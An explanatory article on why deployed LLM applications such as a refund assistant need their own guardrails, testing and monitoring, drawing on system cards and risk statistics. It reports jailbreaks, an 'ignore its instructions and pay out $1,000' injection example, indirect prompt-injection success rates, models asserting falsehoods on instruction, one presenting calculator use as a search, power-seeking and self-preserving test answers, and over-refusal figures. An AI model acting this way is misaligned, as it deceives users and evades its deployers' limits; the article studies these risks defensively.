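# Residual risk after model alignment: why deployed AI applications still need their own testing, guardrails and monitoring

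## What separates an aligned model from a safe application?

Many companies now run products built on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to continue whatever text they receive. A typical example is a retailer's support assistant that can issue refunds. The company that develops the underlying model also trains it to behave well, for instance to decline harmful requests and follow legitimate instructions. This training, called model-level alignment, makes bad behaviour rarer, but the assistant can still send a refund to a thief, turn away a customer who is owed money, or quote a returns policy that expired last month. Safety engineers call the risk that remains after protective measures residual risk. For a product like this, much of the work of finding and reducing that risk happens outside the model.

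### One refund, from message to payment

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent, meaning a model that takes actions through tools, into three components: the model, the tools and the instructions. A shop's customer service assistant needs a few more. Suppose a customer types into the chat window that a kettle arrived broken. The interface sends the model this message along with the system prompt, which contains the retailer's standing instructions, and any data the retailer attaches, such as the order record and the returns policy. The model then produces either a reply or a request to run a tool, in this case a function that pays a refund. Ordinary software checks that request against the assistant's permissions, which set whether it may pay refunds, to which accounts and up to what sum. Filters may screen the text on its way in and out. The application consists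 of all these parts and the people who use it.

The model provider trains the model and supplies it to others, while the deployer, here the retailer, builds or runs the application. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, and the legal definitions of these roles vary by statute. The provider normally can't see the retailer's returns policy or payment system, and the retailer normally has no say in how the model is trained.

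The retailer does control much else. *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on a forum for the e-commerce platform Shopify, came from a developer who was building almost exactly this product. The developer planned a hard limit on each refund at the value of the order or $200, an automatic pause and handover to a person after a run of errors, and a receipt for every action for later audit. These controls would work the same way with any model.

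### What training changes, and what it cannot settle

Providers usually align a model in stages. They first train it on examples of the behaviour they want. Then they have it produce many answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. This makes bad answers less likely but not impossible, and the same question can get different answers on different occasions. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude may not fit the description. They trace most foreseeable cases of unsafe behaviour to a few causes, including harmful values, a lack of practical wisdom, and limited knowledge of the deployment context.

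Better values would not remove that particular cause. The model receives only text, and Claude "typically can't verify who it is speaking with", as Askell and Carlsmith put it. The retailer has the login system and order records that can establish whether the person typing is the one who bought the kettle.

The policy text can also be out of date. If the retailer cuts its returns window from 60 days to 30 and nobody replaces the old document, a model that follows it perfectly will grant refunds the shop no longer owes. Anthropic faced a similar problem during the 2024 US election, when it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an outside partner, to find out when Claude might provide outdated information. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company then added a banner to Claude.ai that directed people with election questions to authoritative sources such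 as TurboVote. This change to the application gave users a current source regardless of the age of the model's training data.

A safe application also has to account for how much a mistake could cost. A $15 refund and a $1,500 refund differ only by a number in the model's function call, but the retailer's loss depends on the amount, whether the bank can reverse the payment, and how often the error recurs. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on factors such as reversibility, account permissions and financial impact. It lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows.

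A retailer can put much of the missing information into the system prompt, such as the customer's login status, today's date and the $200 ceiling. The assistant's safety then depends on the retailer supplying true and current facts, and testing the model alone cannot check whether it does.

### Hazard, harm and residual risk

Safety engineering has settled terms for this sort of problem. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm, and residual risk is the risk that remains after risk reduction measures. The guide doesn't define severity, but a related guide for medical devices, ISO/IEC's *Guide to the development and inclusion of aspects of safety*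 (2019), defines it as a measure of the possible consequences of a hazard. Likelihood is a looser term than probability. The European Union Agency for Railways defines it as the "chance of something happening", whether measured or judged, and whether expressed in numbers or words.

For the support assistant, the hazard is its power to move money based on a conversation. The term "harm" fits less neatly, because money leaving the retailer's account is not obviously damage to property, and a customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses has not been injured. These terms apply here only if we extend harm to include financial loss, which is reasonable. Askell and Carlsmith do this when they list physical, psychological, financial and societal harms together.

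The 2014 guide also breaks the probability of harm into parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. If one treats these as links in a chain, they multiply:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(hazardous event, given exposure) × P(nobody averts the harm, given the event)

A hypothetical example shows why the breakdown is useful. Suppose 300 of every 10,000 conversations contain a refund claim that the policy does not cover. The assistant approves 2% of those claims, or six, and a check before payment stops three of them. The retailer loses $120 on the other three if each refund is $40, or $3,000 if each is $1,000. More alignment training might lower the 2%. The other figures depend on who can reach the assistant, what check runs before payment and how large a refund the tool allows, all of which the retailer sets.

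ISO/IEC's guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and states that every product carries some residual risk. Under this definition, a safe assistant can still make some wrong payments. Somebody has to decide how many are tolerable, which is a separate problem from counting them.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) take the point about context much further. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about a model's safety is meaningful only if it specifies where and how people will use the model.

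Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the phishing email. It might mention a close deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many honest office emails do. The malice lies in the attachment or the linked page, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that alignment training will both let misuse through and turn innocent people away, and that the main defences belong where attackers use the output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

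None of this requires a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its training. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an attack in which a user orders the refund assistant to ignore its instructions and pay out $1,000. A well-trained model will often refuse that, but it has no obvious reason to refuse a customer who politely asks for a refund and lies about a broken kettle.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) addresses the same difficulty. When a safety system infers context from the wording of a request, an adversary can invent that context. The paper proposes establishing it through checks on the user instead, such as verifying institutional affiliation or running the know-your-customer checks that banks use. The retailer's login is a modest example of a check on the user.

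Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in the text a model reads). They set aside people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. This limit matters for a refund assistant, because much of what can go wrong with one is accidental. A retailer also wants the model to have the order record, whereas a phisher has every reason to withhold context. The retailer can therefore supply the context that is unavailable in the phishing case, but somebody has to do that work properly.

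Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied in May 2024 with a post titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment context, and that choosing between them requires care. He objects to blanket statements that rule out either approach.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded that alignment is not useless and that some content is bad however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They had also listed non-consensual intimate imagery, but corrected their essay to remove it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person depicted consented. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is worthwhile, because refusing all nudes is a far smaller loss than refusing all emails.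 Askell and Carlsmith reason similarly about biological weapons. They want Claude to withhold serious help even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because the harm would be so great if that guess were wrong.

O'Keefe therefore has the better general rule. A measure belongs in the model when the content is harmful in itself, or when the harm is severe enough to justify refusing some honest people. Refund requests meet neither condition. A shop cannot refuse them all, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that deciding which ones to grant requires records outside the model.

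ISO/IEC's guide ranks inherently safe design ahead of guards and information for users, because even well-designed guards can fail or people can defeat them. Inherently safe design means eliminating a hazard or reducing risk through the design of the product, which here is the whole assistant rather than the model alone. A refund tool that cannot pay more than the order cost fits that description better than a model that has learned to be careful with money.

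### Upstream and downstream

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the two kinds of work upstream and downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns the general model, such as whether it could evade human control or help someone build a weapon. Its evidence comes from capability tests and from red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Downstream safety is the older tradition of aviation and medical devices, which assesses a system in its context of use. For example, a humanoid robot needs limits on its force when it handles frail people in a care home. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

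A model provider is like a parts supplier who must vouch for a component without knowing what it will go into. Car makers have a standard that allows for this, but McDermid and colleagues report from experience with an electric motor that it is hard to apply. The motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

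Upstream results are also hard to interpret downstream. Safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations or fewer, whereas in evaluations of models, jailbreaks have succeeded some tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues call this a very long way from acceptable risk but then question whether it is, because the answer depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out. A jailbreak that makes a refund assistant write a rude poem causes the retailer some embarrassment, but the same success rate against the payment function would be intolerable.

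McDermid and colleagues want upstream findings to inform downstream analysis. They suggest adapting the hazard and operability study, a method from the process industries in which engineers check a design against a list of prompt words. The words apply easily to refunds. *Omission* means the assistant fails to pay a refund the shop owes, and *commission* means it pays one the shop does not owe. *Too much* means it pays more than the shop owes, and *other than* might mean it pays the right sum into the wrong account. Connecting such deviations to known weaknesses of language models is harder. They call their proposal for doing so speculative, and their paper is conceptual, with no experiment.

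### Four kinds of work

Because no analysis before launch will find every problem, they want developers to reduce uncertainty before release, monitor systems in operation, and investigate incidents to keep problems from recurring. For a deployer, this means evaluation, guardrails, monitoring and incident response.

Evaluation means testing the finished assistant on honest and dishonest refund claims before customers use it. A guardrail is a control outside the model's judgement that checks, blocks or limits the assistant's inputs, outputs or actions. OpenAI's developer documentation describes one for sensitive actions such as cancelling an order. The model can request the action, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. Monitoring means collecting and examining records of real use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be easier than judging requests one at a time, because an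 account with hundreds of queries gives an analyst far more evidence. Incident response starts once something has gone wrong, when someone must stop the payments, find out which part of the application failed, tell the people affected and fix the fault.

Providers do some of this work too. Anthropic evaluates its models before launch and afterwards uses automated classifiers and human reviewers to detect harm and enforce its usage policy. When tests showed that a tool for operating computers could help people produce and distribute spam, Anthropic added safeguards that included an option to disable the tool for accounts showing signs of misuse. A retailer benefits from this work, but it cannot count on the provider's systems to detect an assistant misreading a returns window, because that error doesn't violate the usage policy.

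## How much does one model's failure rate depend on the product around it?

Anthropic releases a system card with each new model, describing the tests it ran before launch. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, gives most results on harmful requests for the same model and the same requests in two settings. One is the API, the interface through which a deployer's software sends text to the model, with no system prompt. The other is claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, with a near-final version of its system prompt. The model helped with the harm in 5.33% of test requests through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai.

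Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran these tests without those safeguards, so the results can be reported under either name.

### One model, two settings

The main test uses single requests that are clearly harmful or break Anthropic's usage policy, across 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). The harmless response rate was 94.67% on the API, with a margin of error of 0.73 percentage points, and 99.53% on claude.ai, with a margin of 0.08. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times as high on the API as on claude.ai.

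In both settings, Anthropic switched off its other production safeguards, including real-time probes and offline monitoring, so the main difference between the settings is the system prompt. API customers normally have more protection than the 5.33% figure reflects, because Anthropic applies some of those safeguards to API traffic too.

The grading was deliberately strict. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one test it declined to name a dose for injection, then described specific ways to make an injection safer. Anthropic flagged many answers like this for their procedural detail, even though they discouraged drug use. A charity that works with people who inject drugs might want that answer and a homework helper for teenagers should never give it, but Anthropic's graders had to apply the same standard to both.

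The system prompt also raised over-refusal on requests that touch sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, from 0% on the API to 0.34% (±0.06) on claude.ai. Harmful answers fell by much more, 4.86 points, but in most products honest requests outnumber harmful ones. At these rates, once a product receives more than about 14 honest sensitive requests for every harmful one, the prompt adds more mistaken refusals than it removes harmful answers. A health information service could easily exceed that ratio. The prompt may still be worth using, because an unnecessary refusal usually does less damage than a harmful answer, but a deployer needs to know its own traffic to judge.

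### What the instructions contain

One of the instructions behind these results tells Claude not to suggest physical discomfort as a substitute for self-harm. Clinicians dispute such methods, which include holding ice cubes, and research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. Another instruction tells Claude to leave out exact numbers about food and diet if what the user writes suggests disordered eating. A third tells it to refer users to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of an older line that has closed. A helpline number, like a retailer's returns window, can change after training ends, and a deployer can correct it by editing a sentence in the instructions.

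Anthropic also used the prompt to address a problem its reviewers found shortly before launch. Fable 5.1 sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. Anthropic added language steering Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is, but this only partly fixed the problem.

System prompts can make behaviour worse too. Anthropic's honesty tests included system prompts that asked the model to assert things it knew to be false. The model complied more often than recent Claude models did when it judged the falsehood to be low in harm. If a retailer instructs its assistant to describe every late parcel as on schedule, the assistant may therefore do so.

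Few deployers will match either of Anthropic's two settings. A shop's assistant, unlike the bare API, has a system prompt, but that prompt may cover refunds and delivery times without mentioning self-harm or drugs. The assistant's failure rate on harmful requests could be close to 5.33%, close to 0.47%, or outside that range, and the shop would have to test the assistant to find out.

### Whole conversations

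A single request gives a user one chance to get a harmful answer. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.30% (±0.34) of single API requests about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately in only 60% (±14) of multi-turn test conversations on the subject. With the claude.ai system prompt, the multi-turn figure was 94% (±7).

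The length of the conversations probably explains only part of the drop from 99.30% to 60%. If a conversation had ten answers, each with an independent 99.3% chance of being harmless, the chance that all ten were harmless would be 0.993¹⁰, or about 93%. To bring that down to 60%, each answer would need a failure rate of about 5%, seven times the single-request rate. The two tests also use different standards. The single-turn test measures whether an answer facilitated harm, while a conversation has to satisfy a rubric written for its risk area.

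The model's behaviour over a long conversation also matters. Anthropic's reviewers found that, in several harm areas, Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Tests of single requests cannot catch the second failure. In tests on violent extremism, the model was slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona when the user framed the request as an academic or historical exercise.

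When Fable 5.1 validated self-harm or a user's fear of seeking help, the same response also discouraged self-harm and pointed the user to human support, so the 60% does not mean that four in ten suicidal users would get dangerous advice. Anthropic still considers the validating statements undesirable. The 14-point margin of error is wide. If it is a conventional 95% interval, the test included only about 50 conversations. That is too few to show whether Fable 5.1 improved on Mythos 5, which scored 54% (±14), but enough to show a large difference between the API and claude.ai. The other Claude models in the comparison also scored higher on claude.ai (90% to 100%) than on the API (58% to 69%).

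The child safety results were similar. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% (±6) of conversations on the API and 100% of those on claude.ai. In some of the API failures, it accepted an academic or protective reason for a question and gave specific detail about grooming tactics. Anthropic judged that this detail would not meaningfully help an abuser because it is also available in literature written to protect children.

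These results led Anthropic to encourage developers who use the API to put protections in their system prompts and, where users may be in distress, to apply safeguards comparable to those on claude.ai. The claude.ai prompt is public, so developers can borrow from it, but copying all of it would be a mistake for some products. Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults, whereas a tutoring company may serve children, and Anthropic's usage policy requires additional safeguards from business customers who serve children.

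OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that updating ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65–80%. By comparison, Anthropic's system prompt cut failures in its suicide and self-harm conversations by 85%, from 40% to 6%. The tests differ too much to show which method works better, but a deployer can write a system prompt in an afternoon, while it usually has to wait for the provider to retrain a model.

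### A case without a gain

The claude.ai system prompt made no measurable difference in multi-turn conversations about elections. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 90% (±5) of them on the API and 88% (±6) on claude.ai, well within the margins of error. Among other models, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 91% to 87% with the system prompt, Claude Fable 5 rose from 88% to 93%, and Claude Opus 5 stayed at 91%.

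One weak answer came after a user repeatedly asked, with a new framing each time, for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. Fable 5.1 kept declining, but in doing so it described how someone could construct such a list. According to Anthropic, the political instruction in the claude.ai prompt is to treat different viewpoints even-handedly. That would do little against this kind of failure, which may be why the prompt didn't help. A deployer that borrows the prompt should expect it to work on the problems it was written for.

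### Newer models can do worse

Anthropic reran the single-request test on several earlier models. These are the failure rates, with margins in percentage points:

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (±0.73) | 0.47% (±0.08) | 11-fold |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% (±0.21) | 0.46% (±0.07) | 7-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% (±0.15) | 0.80% (±0.07) | 4-fold |
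| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% (±0.16) | 1.46% (±0.14) | 2.5-fold |

Fable 5.1, which replaced Fable 5, failed about 74% more often than its predecessor on the bare API, but the two models' failure rates were indistinguishable on claude.ai. A developer who switched to Fable 5.1 on the API without a protective system prompt would have seen the full increase in failures.

The ranking of models also depends on the setting. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 on the API but failed about three times as often on claude.ai. This may be because Fable 5.1 follows safety instructions more closely, or because the models' system prompts differ. A deployer who chose between them by their API results would pick the one that did worse in a finished product.

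Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate on single requests than Opus 5's. The difference came mainly from requests about illegal substances, which also accounted for most of Fable 5.1's gap with Opus 5. In multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. When it worked as an agent on coding and computer tasks without Anthropic's extra production safeguards, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

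Yet according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the same model outscored all of the company's earlier models on a broad automated alignment audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. It was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. A model can become more careful about its own actions while becoming slightly more willing to share information about drugs, so a deployer who reads only the overall alignment result could miss a regression in the area its product depends on.

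Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November release, in which both versions share one underlying model and Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, warns that the model behaves differently from earlier ones in a few ways, and it covers instructions written for earlier models. A system prompt that worked well with Fable 5.1 therefore needs testing again with Fable 5.2.

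OpenAI's models, like Anthropic's, can regress from one version to the next. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the score on one of OpenAI's tests fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5. If the remainder counts as failures, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Mowshowitz thought the earlier score was far too high for a realistic test and complained that OpenAI had not described exactly what it was measuring. An easy test would make the older model look safer than it was, but the newer model still did worse on it.

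### How far to trust the percentages

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built", so the choice of questions matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.1's harmless response rate of 98.76% (±0.29) in an earlier system card is well above Fable 5.1's 94.67% on the API, but we can't tell from these numbers which model is safer, because the older test used only English and Anthropic has kept revising its tests since. Comparisons within one card are much more reliable than comparisons between cards because Anthropic reruns older models for each new card.

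Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results. It ran most of the evaluations itself, and its own experts set the standards. One of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, played the users, and people in distress may write quite differently. But Anthropic chose strict grading and published results that make its newest model look worse than the previous one, which gives some reason to believe the figures. Outside firms also tested parts of the system. In the cybersecurity tests, Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI models, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker obtained useful information on two questions, both dual-use. That result is reassuring about cybersecurity, but it doesn't verify the elevenfold difference between the API and claude.ai.

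Anthropic selected the test requests to cover its policy areas rather than sampling them at random from real use, so 5.33% is the failure rate among harmful test requests, not the share of all conversations that go wrong. If one in a thousand messages to a product were harmful and the test rates held, the bare API would produce about 53 harmful answers per million messages and claude.ai about five. The real rates could be higher if attackers make more persistent attempts than the test included, or lower if most harmful requests fall in areas where the model does well. Because Anthropic used the same test in both settings, the evidence that its system prompt helps is strong, but the size of the benefit depends on the mix of requests. The benefit might be close to zero in a product whose users mostly wanted help with election campaigns.

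## When is a low failure rate low enough?

A failure rate is hard to judge without knowing how much the product is used. If a product handles N requests and each has probability p of failing, the deployer should expect N × p failures.

A hypothetical product has a million conversations a month, 2% of them on a risky subject such as drugs or self-harm. If those 20,000 conversations failed at the rates Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests, the product would have about 1,066 failures a month at the bare API's rate of 5.33%, or 94 a month (about three a day) at claude.ai's rate of 0.47%. Real conversations would fail at different rates, since many are harmless and some run much longer than one request.

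The count also depends on what the deployer treats as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication with three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other failure to refuse, and those two plus gibberish. A drugs charity, for example, might accept many of the answers that Anthropic's strict graders flagged and count far fewer than 1,066 failures in the same transcripts.

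### The cost of each failure

Expected harm is the expected number of failures times their average severity, so the same failure rate can justify different decisions. Suppose the deployer has reduced failures to 94 a month, a rate of 0.47%, and could pay $20,000 a month for a reviewer who would stop 84 of them. If the average failure costs $5, the reviewer prevents $420 of loss a month and isn't worth hiring. At $250, the saving is $21,000, slightly more than the reviewer's pay. At $5,000, it is $420,000, and going without the reviewer would be hard to defend.

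An average is a poor guide when a few failures are far worse than the rest, as when 93 answers are merely awkward and one contributes to a death. For severe harms, the deployer also needs the chance of at least one failure. If n requests fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one conversation in a million ends in catastrophe, a product with a million conversations a month has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in its first month. For a 95% chance of no failures in a month with 20,000 risky conversations, the failure rate per risky conversation would have to be below about 1 in 390,000.

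### Attackers can try again

The same formula shows why a low success rate per attack can be misleading. Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which reaches an agent through material such as emails, has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks from public competitions because they worked on many models. The chance that at least one attack succeeds against Fable 5.1 is 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after 10 and 1.0% after 15.

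Anthropic reports five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07% per attempt. If attempts were independent, the formula would give 0.70% after 10 attempts and 1.05% after 15, almost exactly what Gray Swan found, though five successes are too few to show that the attempts are independent. Using the rounded rate of 0.1% would give 1.0% and 1.5%, making persistence seem to help the attacker less than independence predicts.

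Other models had more failures, and theirs were not independent. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.4% after one attempt to 4.8% after 15, compared with about 5.8% if failures were independent. For Claude Fable 5, it rose from 0.6% to 6.5%, compared with an expected 8.6%. Rounding cannot explain either gap. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much weaker than others, so further attempts on a robust one add little to the attacker's chance of success. Clustering is clearer in a coding test where Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. About 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended thinking on. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, those successes would have broken about 18 of them, but they broke only seven. Fixing a few weak points could therefore remove most of a deployer's risk.

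A deployer should also check whether an attack success rate is per attempt or per scenario. When the same attacker targeted Fable 5.1 as it operated a computer, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, which is again 0.07%. The two successes were in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded in two of the 14 scenarios, or 14%. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the target like this, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A deployer can make repeated attempts harder still by limiting how often one account may try.

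Such limits help less when one attacker can reach many agents at once. If someone sends a malicious email to 1,000 inboxes and each agent has a 0.07% chance of obeying it, the expected number of compromised agents is 0.7, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, there is a 50% chance that at least one agent obeys. If the email instead works on every agent or on none, there is a 0.07% chance that all 1,000 agents obey it. A company that could survive one compromised inbox but not a thousand should worry more about shared failures.

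### What a clean test proves

Suppose a deployer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. The true rate could still be above zero, because a product with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the deployer needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the deployer needs about 47,000 tests to reach the same conclusion.

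Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the rule in reverse. They calculate that a behaviour that occurs 0.003% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations.

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 scenarios with 10 attempts in each, and with its strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.27% on the success rate. With the safeguards off, however, 29 attempts succeeded, all in just 10 scenarios. Independent successes would have been spread across about 26. Ten attempts at one scenario therefore provide less evidence than ten independent tests. If they count as only one test, the sample size is 110 and the upper bound is 2.7%.

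Testing alone is impractical for the strictest targets. Showing that the illustrative product fails in fewer than 1 in 390,000 risky conversations would take about 1.17 million tests without a failure, equal to nearly five years of the product's risky conversations.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method meant to get more information out of a small test. A prompt the model refuses once may still get a harmful answer if someone sends it often enough. The method therefore measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the bad behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and the paper reports that these highest values grow predictably as the number of prompts increases.

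An invented example shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻³, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻². The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from 3 to 2, when the prompt is ten times rarer. If that pattern holds, the exponent is about 1.33 for one prompt in 10,000 and 0.89 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce a harmful answer about 13% of the time, compared with 1% for the worst prompt in the test. Instead of using two points, Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten highest-scoring prompts. Their score is −log(−log p), which should rise in a straight line with log n.

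The method was tested on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have been far off. Most of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

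For speed, most of these forecasts covered only the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points, though multiple-choice answers may not reflect how the model would behave in open-ended use.

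All of this assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to refusals, or users who change their habits when a new model arrives. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt could easily succeed more often than forecast.

Researchers have since found ways to measure very low rates with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample answers from an unsafe model, where harmful ones are common, and reweight them to match the model under test. They can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt from 500 samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their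 probabilities. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal representations to find partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and concentrate on those. Their method needs no extra training, but deployers who use a closed model through an API normally can't see these representations, so methods like this are mainly useful to providers.

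Developers can also forecast a new model's behaviour from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply, and having the new model write a replacement. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and its median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

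*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), the paper behind that study, reports a much larger miss. The forecast was that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 behaviours tracked, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But they were closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, and large changes are what a deployer most needs to know about before switching models.

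Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were within roughly a factor of three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours involving agents, which rarely appear in chats that old. A deployer with permission to use its own recent logs has better data.

### How many people are exposed

Forecasting p still requires an estimate of how many users raise risky subjects. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that, with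 800 million weekly users, the first two groups contain 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

ChatGPT has since grown to more than a billion users as of August 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's figures. We can't reliably update the 1.2 million figure from that total, because it may not count weekly users and the shares may have changed.

These shares are hard to measure because the conversations are rare. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking appear in about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages would raise about 1,000 false alarms, twice the number of real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly.

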